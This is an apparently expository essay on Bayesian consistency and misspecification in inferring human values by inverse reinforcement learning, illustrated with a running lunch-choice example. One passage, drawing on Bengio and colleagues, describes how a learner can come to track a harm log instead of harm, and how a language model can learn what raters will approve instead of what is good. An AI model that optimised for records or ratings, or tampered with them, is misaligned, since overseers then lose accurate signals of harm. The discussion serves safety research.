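Diaconis and Freedman use a weaker kind of merging, in which two learners' forecasts only have to become indistinguishable for bounded quantities that vary continuously with the data. They prove that if the distribution of the data varies continuously with the hypothesis, and the hypothesis varies continuously with the distribution, then a prior is consistent at every hypothesis exactly when every other Bayesian is certain that their own forecasts will merge with those of a learner who uses that prior.

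To see why, consider a Bayesian who already knows the true hypothesis and always forecasts from it. If the learner's forecasts merge with this person's, the learner's forecasts converge to the true distribution and its posterior converges to the truth. Conversely, suppose the learner's prior is consistent everywhere, meaning that its posterior converges to the truth whatever the truth is, and a colleague has any other prior. By Doob's theorem, the colleague is certain that their own posterior will converge to the truth too, so they are certain that their forecasts will merge with the learner's.

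Every Bayesian learner is certain that it will converge to the truth, but few have a prior that makes everyone else certain of it too. With Linero's half-Cauchy prior, for example, a learner is certain that it will find the distribution of lunch times, but a colleague who thinks the times follow some smooth curve other than the designer's guess can predict that the learner will end up believing the guess. Proofs that a Bayesian learner converges under the true distribution don't rely on the learner's certainty. According to *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures*, they usually need assumptions under which non-Bayesian methods converge too.

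### Testing a prior on imagined data

Diaconis and Freedman also suggest a practical test, which they call the "what if" method. The designer chooses a prior, makes up some data, computes the posterior, and asks whether it would be reasonable to believe after seeing such data. If not, the designer changes the prior. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed a "device of imaginary results" in 1950. A designer who tested Dalal's prior for a target with unknown errors this way, using data from the density with three peaks, would see the estimate swing between two wrong answers.

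Diaconis and Freedman calculate how much a small change in the prior can change the posterior, which helps a designer choose which data to imagine. For many priors, this sensitivity equals the highest likelihood that any hypothesis gives to the data, divided by the average likelihood under the prior. It is large when some hypothesis explains the data far better than the prior led the designer to expect.

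For example, suppose a designer thinks a person wants a lunch of about 600 calories, with a standard deviation of 100, and that single lunches vary around the person's target with the same standard deviation. The ratio is about 1.4 for one lunch of 600 calories and about 11,500 for one of 1,200, so the second lunch is the one to try. Such data are improbable under the prior, so a designer who simulated people only from the prior would rarely see them.

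Designers of a value learner can run this test before deployment by simulating people with known preferences, including people they consider unlikely, and checking whether the learner recovers those preferences. The test can expose a bad prior, but simulating a finite number of people can't show that the learner would succeed with everyone.

### Which hypotheses a computable learner finds

Doob's theorem does not identify which hypotheses belong to the exceptional null set. *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) answers part of this question for computable priors, whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025), by the same researchers, argues that such priors are a more realistic model of actual reasoners.

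Their answer uses a concept from the theory of algorithmic randomness. A hypothesis is Schnorr random relative to a prior if no program can produce an endless list of open regions that all contain it, where the nth region has a prior probability that the program can calculate and that is at most 2^(−n). Under a flat prior on the chance of pastry, a chance of exactly 70% isn't random, because a program can list shorter and shorter intervals around 0.7. Nor is any other number that a program can calculate, if its prior probability is zero. But the random numbers together have prior probability 1.

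Huttegger and colleagues prove that the learner's beliefs converge to any true hypothesis that is Schnorr random, provided that some sequence of computable estimates also converges to it, as observed frequencies converge to true probabilities. More exactly, suppose a program can list an open region of hypotheses and calculate the region's prior probability. Then, almost surely under the true hypothesis, the region's posterior probability tends to 1 if the truth lies inside it and to 0 if it doesn't. This also holds for distributions on the whole numbers, where Freedman found his counterexamples.

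Randomness is sufficient for success but not necessary. The lunch learner finds a chance of 70%, even though 70% isn't random, because its posterior is consistent throughout the prior's support. Huttegger and colleagues prove a converse, that for every nonrandom hypothesis, some model with the same prior fails there. But they prove it with a model that assigns the data no probability distribution at that hypothesis, and they don't know whether a less artificial failure is always possible.

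Failures arise more naturally in Freedman's models. Huttegger and colleagues prove a computable version of his 1965 result. A program can list open, dense sets of pairs, each consisting of a prior and a truth, such that the posterior is inconsistent for every pair that belongs to all the sets. They also show that every open region a program can list contains a computable prior and a computable hypothesis at which the learner fails, even though that learner finds every hypothesis that is Schnorr random relative to its prior. The exceptions can therefore be hypotheses simple enough to write down, which are often the ones that interest scientists most. Giving such a hypothesis positive prior probability would make the learner converge to it if it were true, but could prevent convergence to other hypotheses, as in Freedman and Diaconis's example with a point mass.

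This answers in general which truths are safe, but designers can't use it to check whether the truth about a real person is one of them. Ten thousand lunches narrow the person's value difference to a short interval, and every interval, however short, contains both numbers that are random relative to a bell-shaped prior and numbers that aren't, so more lunches wouldn't settle the matter. The random hypotheses have probability 1, but only under the learner's own prior, and the designers wanted a reason to trust the learner that didn't depend on sharing its prior. They would do better to choose a prior that is consistent at every hypothesis in the set, because then it doesn't matter which ones are random.

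## When different values explain the same behaviour

No prior lets a learner tell apart hypotheses that predict the same data, such as a love of pastry and a weakness for its smell. Suppose a person values salad 0.847 more than pastry but has a habit of reaching for pastry that adds 1.694 to pastry's pull at the counter without making them enjoy it more. The net pull towards pastry is 0.847, so the Boltzmann rule predicts that they choose pastry at 70% of lunches. It predicts the same for someone who values pastry 0.847 more than salad and has no habit.

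The odds between these two hypotheses therefore never change. Suppose the learner starts with 60% on "wants pastry", 20% on "wants salad, but has the habit" and 20% on "wants salad and has no habit". After thirty lunches with 21 pastries, the last hypothesis has fallen to about 1 in 100,000, and the other two stand at 75% and 25%, where they will stay however many more lunches the learner observes.

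A learner that allows any value difference and any strength of habit has the same problem, because it can infer only the sum of the two from the lunches. Suppose both have normal priors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. With unlimited data, the learner becomes certain that the sum is 0.847, but its estimate of the value difference settles at 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.71. It still gives a probability of 27% to the person preferring salad. That probability depends on the designers' assumption about habits, which can't be tested by observing more lunches. If they think habits are weak and use a standard deviation of 0.1 for them, the probability is practically zero, and if they use 3, it is 46%.

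### What choices leave open about rewards

Researchers have known about this problem since they began working on IRL. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a constant reward function, which gives everything the same score, makes all behaviour optimal. If the human model assumes that people always act optimally, "this person doesn't care about anything" fits every possible record of behaviour. The Boltzmann rule removes that explanation, because under this rule a person who valued all options equally would pick them equally often.

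The same behaviour can still have more than one explanation. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone moving from A to B, who may like B or dislike A. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, proves a similar result for behaviour that shifts with new information exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. If a person chooses pastry over salad 70% of the time, and 80% when it rains, rain has shifted the difference in value by 0.54 in pastry's favour. The shift doesn't reveal whether rain makes pastry better or salad worse.

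When people plan ahead, even more combinations of values can explain the same behaviour. Suppose only the canteen across the road sells pastry. The person can eat a salad now, worth 0.95, or walk over and eat a pastry at the next step, when rewards count for 90% as much. If the pastry is worth 2 and the walk nothing, going for pastry is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the pastry is worth only 1 but the walk is worth 0.9, going is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 1, which is also 1.8. The Boltzmann rule predicts pastry at 70% of lunches in both cases.

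This is a case of potential-based shaping, which Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, meaning each situation the person can be in. With a discount factor β, the reward for taking action a in state s can change to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of h in the next state) − h(s)

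without any effect on behaviour. In the example, h is 1 at the far canteen and 0 everywhere else. Whatever h adds on the way into a state it takes away on the way out, so over a whole plan only −h(starting state) remains, and that is the same for every plan.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out the full set of reward functions behind a given behaviour, for people who plan ahead and choose by a version of the Boltzmann rule. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the person takes action a in state s. As Shehab and colleagues restate the result, one can choose any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function then fits:

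r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + v(s) − β × (expected value of v in the next state).

So a learner that knows the person's behaviour perfectly still lacks one number, v(s), for each state. The simplest choice is to set every v(s) to zero, which leaves r(s, a) = ln π(a|s). Rawat and Rust point out that this reward function fits any behaviour perfectly. In the canteen example, it gives −0.36 for setting out across the road, −1.20 for salad and 0 for the pastry, because a person who has reached the far canteen always eats one. The learner would conclude that this person likes setting out more than eating salad and gets nothing from the pastry.

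### When the ambiguity does harm

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible given several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons, and which uses this ambiguity affects. An ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same result. Shaping is harmless for a system that predicts or plans in the surroundings where it learned, but it can do harm elsewhere, as the two explanations for the walk across the road show.

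| Situation | Chance of crossing the road if pastry is worth 2 and the walk 0 | Chance if pastry is worth 1 and the walk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions, discount factor 0.9 | 70% | 70% |
| Person in more of a hurry, discount factor 0.5 | 51% | 61% |
| Person knows the far canteen is closed | 28% | 49% |

If the far canteen is closed and the salad has run out, a system that settled on the second explanation would send the person there anyway and rate the result almost as highly as getting a salad.

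The lower rows also show how to remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not different enough to distinguish two reward functions if shaping each function in its own environment can make them identical. For example, watching someone in two canteens that differ only in wall colour reveals no more about their values than watching them in one.

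This works only if the reward function stays the same across the observations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two experts who share a reward function but differ in their discount rates and surroundings. That is easy to arrange with two robots but seldom true of two diners, so for people it is more realistic to observe the same person in different places. Even then, the person's values may change over time. Shehab and colleagues allow for this and find that the ambiguity then arises again at every step. They reduce it by preferring reward functions that change rarely or depend on few features, but these preferences are assumptions about the person that the behaviour itself doesn't support.

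Restricting the reward function can also help identify it. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for recovering a reward that depends on the state but not on the action, and one that stays fixed up to a known deadline, generalising earlier results by Kim and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues. A deadline helps because only the immediate reward counts at the last step, so a person who still crosses the road then must like the walk. If rewards depend only on the state, shaping can use only functions h whose expected next value is the same for every available action. This may still leave the reward ambiguous. For example, mornings and evenings alternate whatever a person does, so their choices of breakfast or dinner don't show which part of the day they enjoy more.

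Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, for example that skipping lunch is always worth zero. This determines all the other rewards. But Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the model can fit the data perfectly and still get both the rewards and its predictions for new conditions wrong. Economists often build the model to make those predictions. In Rawat and Rust's example, they estimated Danish drivers' preferences under high car taxes to predict the effects of lower ones. Rawat and Rust add that some such predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data, so researchers have reason to check their particular question before giving up.

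Constants and scale matter less. If b is unknown, choices reveal only b times the value difference, but the better lunch is the same for every positive b. Scale matters when two people want the last pastry and the system has to decide who wants it more. A constant added at every step is harmless if all plans have the same number of steps, but otherwise it can make longer plans look better or worse than they are.

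### Separating what people want from how they choose

So far, the learner has known how the person turns values into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what it can infer without knowing this. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The planner is a human model that the learner has to infer along with the values. They also assume the learner has perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour in every situation, so more data can't help.

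Their first result is that every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because each can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever reward function it receives. A theorem of Everitt and colleagues implies that if a system has to act on this knowledge alone, then whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Three silly explanations do well by this measure:

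- The person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and always does what they want most at that moment.
- The person wants, at every moment, not to do what they are doing, and always does what they want least.

Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour also gives a program for it, because applying the planner to the reward function produces that behaviour. A few more lines turn such a program into any of the three explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

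The true pair also has a mirror image, which reverses the sign of every reward and has a planner that undoes the reversal. In the lunch example, suppose b is −1 and salad is worth 0.847 more than pastry. This person picks the worse option more often, so they have pastry at 70% of lunches. The two pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment, so testing new menus would not distinguish them. Designers who only consider positive values of b exclude the mirror image, perhaps without noticing that they have made a choice.

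The damage depends on how many bits longer one explanation is than the other. Under Solomonoff's prior each extra bit halves the weight, and no data will change the resulting odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. If the mirror image needs 10 extra bits to encode the reversal, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth, which may be good enough. But if the true pair is 100 bits longer than "the person wants to do exactly what they are doing", the odds against it are about 10^30 to 1.

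Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is much longer. A full account of human bias would have to include a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are irrational, and even the same person can give different answers when the order of the questions changes. Nobody has found a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour, despite centuries of trying. The disagreement seems to me the best evidence, because if two people judge the same behaviour differently, their judgements must depend on something besides the behaviour.

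They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply. They compare this to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, since an answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it the learner needs a view on how honest and self-aware people are. Yet people often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions. Dearnaley's advice to tell an AI about human cognitive biases from the start would supply some of these assumptions.

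### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to rely only on weak assumptions. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that attributed this to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could do it again.

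One approach to inferring what a person wants assumes that they plan in the same way in similar tasks. The same behaviour could still come from someone who wants the opposite and plans in a way that works against their own wants. The approach therefore also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. A neural network was then trained to imitate the person's planning and used to work backwards from behaviour to rewards.

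The demonstrators were simulated agents in small grid worlds, some short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or too cautious, each with and without random noise. The score was the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum. Averaged over all the demonstrators, the network scored 90% if it first learned from tasks with known rewards and 86% if it started from a near-optimal planner. Its average was 80% when assuming that every demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational and 67% when assuming that every demonstrator was optimal.

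So learning the biases helped, but Shah and colleagues also found that the network's own inaccuracy cost more than this gained. The results for the optimal demonstrator show how far apart prediction and value can be:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, no assumption of competence | 72% | 3% |
| Learned planner, started near optimal | 64% | 89% |
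| Exact planner instead of a network | 26% | 98% |

The researchers measured how accurate the predictions were in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. Several actions are often equally good in these grids, which keeps all the accuracies low. Still, the method that predicted best learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The exact planner scored only 9% on a demonstrator that chose by the Boltzmann rule, because its assumption of near-optimal behaviour was wrong for that demonstrator.

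The assumptions are also harder to defend for people than for simulated agents. Shah and colleagues say that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a planner learned from how someone plays chess may not apply to how they choose lunch. Using tasks with known rewards also requires someone to know already what people want in those tasks.

A person's bias does no harm if the learner knows about it, and it can help. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person walks away from a hole regardless of where the larger reward is, so the learner can't infer the reward's location from their path. An optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward, so the learner can infer where it is.

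*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) also uses tasks with known rewards, and proves what it describes as the first consistency result for a Bayesian IRL method. The method estimates the likelihood from examples, by checking how often similar actions occurred under similar reward functions, instead of assuming a human model. The theorem requires Schwartz's prior condition and a bounded, closed set of reward functions described by finitely many numbers. The number of observations of the new person and the number of examples with known rewards must both grow without limit, and the examples must cover the possible reward functions.

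The posterior then concentrates on reward functions that predict the right behaviour. Mandyam and colleagues treat all such functions as equivalent, so the theorem guarantees convergence to this class, not to the true function within it. If pastry lovers and salad lovers in the examples both ate pastry at 70% of lunches, the method could never distinguish them. In a test on a grid of 25 squares, the method's average reward function would have led an agent to the correct corner but had wrong values for some other squares.

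The method has an advantage over a fixed Boltzmann rule because its likelihood reflects any bias that shows up in the examples. But it needs accurate labels. Mandyam and colleagues suggest taking doctors' aims from their clinical notes, for example, and a note can leave out the real reason for a treatment.

### Inferring beliefs together with preferences

The student who missed the deadline was wrong about how long the paper would take, so a learner has to consider what people believe as well as how they choose. Someone who wants salad will order pastry if they think the salad has gone off, and their order looks the same as a pastry lover's.

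Estimating the person's beliefs as well as their rewards adds many unknowns. With ten states and three actions, knowing the person's behaviour perfectly gives us 20 numbers, but we need 30 for the rewards and another 270 for the person's beliefs about what follows each action. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually deal with this by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which the economists can estimate separately. An economist who assumed this would mistake the student's false belief for a strange preference.

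Researchers can also assume the preferences and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants to win the game. This let them infer what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. It is harder to find a goal that everyone shares equally in everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch, or in what people want from life.

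Knowing the preferences still isn't always enough to predict behaviour in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI system that maximises a known utility and has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the environment where it was trained. In the paper's example, the system chooses between two treatments, and observers want to predict its choice for patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

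Only 40% of the original patients had that level naturally, and they may differ from the rest in ways nobody recorded, so the data don't show how the other 60% would respond at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that match all the data. Under one, the treatments would work for 80% and 20% of patients taking the drug; under the other, for 40% and 80%. An observer can't tell which set the system holds, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

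They also derive exact conditions for ruling out an action. Ruling one out is easier if the new condition was common in the original data, and observations from several environments help. But if observers know that something will change but not how, they can't rule out any action, however much behaviour they have seen. The same reasoning applies to a person who maximises a known utility. A value learner could know exactly what someone wants from lunch but not what they would order after a change in the kitchen, because it doesn't know how they think the change will affect the food.

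### Harm that happened and harm that was recorded

Two hypotheses can also make the same predictions for years, then differ on data that favour the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues describe such a case in their work on bounding the risk of harm. The learner's data include a variable that is supposed to be 1 when harm has occurred. Under one theory it is 1 when harm has occurred, and under the other it is 1 when somebody or something has recorded harm. The theories agree about everything else, so their odds stay at the prior odds as long as the recording works.

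Suppose a canteen logs whether diners fall ill, and the learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 for "the log shows who fell ill" over "the log shows whom the canteen recorded as ill". After 10,000 correct entries, the odds are still 9 to 1. Then a diner collapses while the log is disconnected, and the entry reads "not ill". The learner has other evidence of the collapse, such as an ambulance call, so this entry has a probability of, say, 1% under the first theory. Under the second, which accounts for the disconnection, it has a probability of 99%. The odds shift from 9 to 1 in favour of the first theory, the intended one, to 11 to 1 against it. A second such failure would make them about 1,000 to 1 against.

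The learner has updated correctly, since the second theory does describe how the entries arise. The designers wanted it to care about illness, but its data are about the log. Bengio and colleagues say we shouldn't expect the intended theory to win even if every record is accurate, because accurate records support both theories equally. But they find that a learner that keeps a large enough set of plausible theories will, with high probability, retain both until the first failure. If the intended theory counts tampering with the log as harm, a cautious system could then avoid the first instance of tampering.

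A similar ambiguity arises when a language model learns from human ratings. The hypotheses "this answer is good" and "the rater will call this answer good" make the same predictions as long as raters judge correctly. Every rater's mistake that the model can recognise is evidence for the second hypothesis.

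## When no hypothesis describes the human correctly

In the ambiguous cases above, the true account of the person is still among the learner's hypotheses, so a careful learner can remain unsure. Designers can also leave the true account out. Suppose the person values salad 0.847 more than pastry but chooses pastry at 70% of lunches out of habit, and the designers did not consider habits. The learner has only the two original hypotheses, "prefers pastry" and "prefers salad", and assumes that choices follow the Boltzmann rule.

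Each lunch then adds an average of 0.339 nats to the log-odds for "prefers pastry". (Adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) After 100 lunches, 70 of them with pastry, the odds are (7/3)^40, or about 5 × 10^14 to 1, in favour of the false belief.

### Where the posterior goes

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to beliefs in such cases. Let the observations be independent draws from a true distribution P₀, and consider the hypotheses in the prior's support that have the smallest KL divergence from P₀. Under some regularity conditions, for every neighbourhood U of this set of closest hypotheses,

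posterior(U | first n observations) → 1, almost surely under P₀.

The log-likelihood of a hypothesis h exceeds that of a rival k by an average of KL(P₀, k) − KL(P₀, h) per observation. If h is closer to the truth, P₀, than k is, this gap is positive, so by the law of large numbers the odds of h over k grow exponentially. Posterior consistency is the special case in which the smallest divergence is zero and only the true hypothesis attains it.

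Several hypotheses can tie for closest to the truth, and Berk showed that the posterior then need not settle on one. In a simple example from Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), the learner considers only bell curves with standard deviation 1 whose mean is at most −1 or at least 1. The true mean is 0, so −1 and 1 are equally close, and the learner keeps switching between them, as in Diaconis and Freedman's target example. After 100 observations, the odds typically favor one of these wrong means over the other by nearly 500 million to 1.

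Kleijn and van der Vaart extended Berk's result to infinite-dimensional hypothesis sets. Their conditions resemble those for convergence rates in a correct model, with the closest hypothesis in place of the truth. In one application, a learner estimating an unknown curve can converge to the right curve even if it wrongly assumes that the errors around it follow a normal distribution.

Nobody knows in advance whether a model is correct, so De Blasi and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, recommend choosing a prior that behaves well either way. Walker's 2004 condition requires the square roots of small balls' prior probabilities to have a finite sum, and the 2012 paper extends it to other powers. If the model is correct, the sum needs to be finite for only one power between 0 and 1, but the paper's theorem for wrong models requires a finite sum for every power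 below one half, with balls whose size depends on the power. In two of the paper's examples, the usual condition for a correct model implies the stricter one.

These theorems don't determine which of several equally good explanations the learner will adopt. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) shows which one it adopts in smooth models with a continuum of hypotheses. In Jin's main example, a worker tries to explain a failing career by ability q and circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. Two measures of performance have averages q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a known number between 0 and 1, and the worker observes that both averages are zero. This is consistent with either no ability (q = 0), whatever the circumstances, or ability and circumstances both equal to d.

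Both explanations fit perfectly, but the worker's posterior converges to "no ability". After n observations, the data can exclude only hypotheses more than about 1/√n away from a perfect fit. The hypotheses within that distance of q = 0 form a strip, whose share of the prior shrinks like 1/√n. Those within that distance of the point q = c = d form a disc, whose share shrinks like 1/n. The odds for "no ability" therefore grow like √n. Jin proves that the posterior generally favours explanations that require fewer or less exact coincidences, and that an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which explanation it favours.

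This doesn't help the earlier learner, which could infer only the sum of a value difference and a habit. Each pair with the right sum requires exactly one coincidence, so none becomes more probable relative to the others.

### Closest in prediction, wrong about values

KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts behaviour, so the closest hypothesis can still be very wrong about what the person wants. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) warns that the parameters of the closest hypothesis may have no meaningful interpretation.

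In each row below, the person values salad 0.847 more than pastry and eats lunch seven days a week. The learner allows any value difference but assumes that nothing else affects the choice.

| What the learner's model leaves out | Share of pastry | What the learner comes to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | Salad is worth 0.85 more |
| A habit at every lunch | 70% | Pastry is worth 0.85 more |
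| The same habit, on weekdays only | 59% | Pastry is worth 0.35 more |
| Salad is sold out one day a week | 40% | Salad is worth 0.41 more |
| Salad is sold out three days a week | 60% | Pastry is worth 0.41 more |

The learner becomes arbitrarily certain in every row. Its confidence depends on how much better the best hypothesis fits than the others, and a hypothesis can fit poorly but still fit much better than the others. Suppose the learner again has only the hypotheses "70% pastry" and "30% pastry", and the person has pastry at 95% of lunches. The log-odds for "70% pastry" then grow by 0.76 nats per lunch, more than twice as fast as when that hypothesis is exactly right.

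A designer who checked the model's fit would catch this last error. After 100 lunches the learner would have seen about 95 pastries, while its favoured hypothesis predicts 70 with a standard deviation of 4.6. The designer could also notice that something was wrong in the case of the weekday habit by comparing the pastry rates on weekdays and at weekends, which after ten weeks would typically differ by more than three standard errors. But the designer couldn't tell from this comparison whether the person has a weekday habit or enjoys pastry more on working days.

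No such check can detect a habit that affects every lunch, because the false hypothesis then has a KL divergence of zero.

### When even the closest hypothesis loses

A misspecified learner can also fail to find the closest hypothesis when its hypothesis set is rich. Grünwald and Langford prove this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* for learners that choose among countably many rules for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

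In a lunch version of their construction, each lunch has an endless list of yes-or-no features, and rule k predicts pastry exactly when feature k is "yes". Rule 0 is wrong at 20% of lunches. Every other rule is wrong at 35%, because at the 70% of lunches that are hard, these rules do no better than independent coin tosses, while at the remaining 30% they are all correct. The learner turns each rule into a hypothesis by assuming that the rule's errors occur at random, with the same probability at every lunch.

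After 100 lunches, about 70 of them hard, any particular bad rule has a 1 in 2^70 chance of having been right every time. But the list of rules is endless, so one of the first 2^70 or so has probably been right every time. If the prior weights fall only slightly faster than 1/k, this lucky rule has a prior probability of about 2^(−70). Rule 0 has made about 20 mistakes, which gives the data a likelihood of about 2^(−72). The lucky rule therefore ends up with a higher posterior probability than rule 0, and the advantage of such lucky rules grows with more data. This calculation leaves out terms that matter less as the data accumulate. At the next lunch, the lucky rule is wrong with probability 35%, like all the other bad rules.

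Grünwald and Langford show that the learner's error rate can stay close to 36% forever when a rule with a 20% error rate is available. This can happen even if that rule, rule 0, starts with a prior probability of 99%. If rule 0's hypothesis were true, that prior would guarantee convergence, by the argument for countable sets. But its assumption about random errors is wrong, so it is only the closest hypothesis to the truth, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

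The damage is limited, since a Bayesian learner's long-run error rate is at most about 8% if the best rule is wrong 1% of the time. The construction also needs an infinite supply of rules and a prior that declines slowly. With prior weights of 1/2^k, the lucky rule would have almost no prior probability. A simple non-Bayesian method avoids the problem under any prior that gives every rule positive probability. It picks the rule with the lowest sum of observed error rate and a penalty for low prior probability, and the penalty shrinks as data accumulate.

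Grünwald and Langford expected Bayesians to object that Bayesian inference was not designed for wrong models. Grünwald and Langford reply that people use it on wrong models all the time, because they rarely know how the errors arise. They concede that Bayesians seldom convert yes-or-no rules into probabilities in quite this way.

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found a similar failure in experiments with ordinary regression, where a learner fits a curve to points. They tossed a fair coin for each point. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to noise around zero. On tails, they put the point at (0, 0). The best curve is the flat line y = 0, which was among the hypotheses and had substantial prior probability. The only error in the model was the assumption that the amount of noise is the same everywhere.

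With 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50, the posterior favoured wiggly curves that predicted badly. In the main experiments, which used many independent features instead of polynomials, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the sample grew. Removing the points at (0, 0) fixed the problem, although those points lie exactly on the correct line.

This happens because a Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture of its hypotheses. When many curves agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, their mixture predicts little noise near zero and more noise further out. The mixture fits the real pattern better than any single curve in the model can, so it has a higher likelihood than the flat line, even though its average prediction is worse. Grünwald and van Ommen say that further study is needed to determine whether this happens with real-world data. A model of a human could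 easily contain the same mistake, for example if the person always eats the same set meal on some days and varies a lot on others.

### Tempering the likelihood

The remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen test is to make the learner update more cautiously. They raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior(h) ∝ prior(h) × likelihood(h)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner keeps its prior whatever the data. Values in between give the prior more weight relative to the data than Bayes' rule does. In the example with the lucky rule, η = 1/2 raises the likelihood of rule 0 from 2^(−72) to 2^(−36), while the lucky rule keeps its prior penalty of 2^(−70), so rule 0 ends up far more probable.

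Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data. It favours values for which individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior, rather than the mixture of all of them, predict the next observation well. In the polynomial example it picked about 0.4 and predicted much better than standard Bayes. When the model was correct, it did hardly any worse than standard Bayes. Giving η a prior and learning it by Bayes' rule did not solve the problem.

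But tempering can't add a missing hypothesis. With η = 0.4, the odds for "prefers pastry" after 100 lunches are about 770,000 to 1 instead of 5 × 10^14 to 1, but after 250 lunches they reach 5 × 10^14 to 1 as well. If the learner estimates the value difference as a number, η = 0.4 makes its posterior about 1.6 times as wide, but the centre still moves to the same wrong value.

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that tempering has practically no effect on predictions once the sample is large enough for the posterior to concentrate. Searching for the η that predicts best then becomes an ill-defined problem. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes the same difficulty with inferring η from predictive performance. Tempering is therefore most useful when the hypothesis set is rich relative to the data and the learner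 is fitting noise.

### How much error a reward inference tolerates

In a 2017 essay on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argued that machine learning is good at predicting observable quantities, but that good predictions give little assurance about hidden ones such as preferences. A learner may infer the wrong preferences when a person has information the learner lacks or is following a long-term plan. For example, someone who eats salad for three months before a wedding may not like salad.

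In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determined exactly which errors in the human model are harmless when data are unlimited. Suppose the learner assumes that people follow model f, but they really follow g. The learner picks a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under f. Suppose also that this method would give an acceptable answer if f were correct, and that f can account for all the behaviour g produces. Skalse and Abate prove that the answer is still acceptable exactly when following g is the same as following f with an altered reward function that is an acceptable substitute for the true one.

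If "acceptable" means that the inferred reward function ranks all plans in the same order as the true one, the two can differ only by potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward, or some combination of these. A wrong positive value of b is acceptable because it changes only the scale, but the pastry habit is not, because it acts like extra value for only one option.

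Errors about patience can also reverse a ranking. Suppose pastry is worth 2 and salad 1.2, but pastry requires a walk across the road. The person is in a hurry and discounts the next step by half, so going for pastry is worth only 1 and they usually have salad. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and has the correct values for salad (1.2) and the walk itself (0), it infers that pastry is worth 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A system that could serve either at the counter would serve salad.

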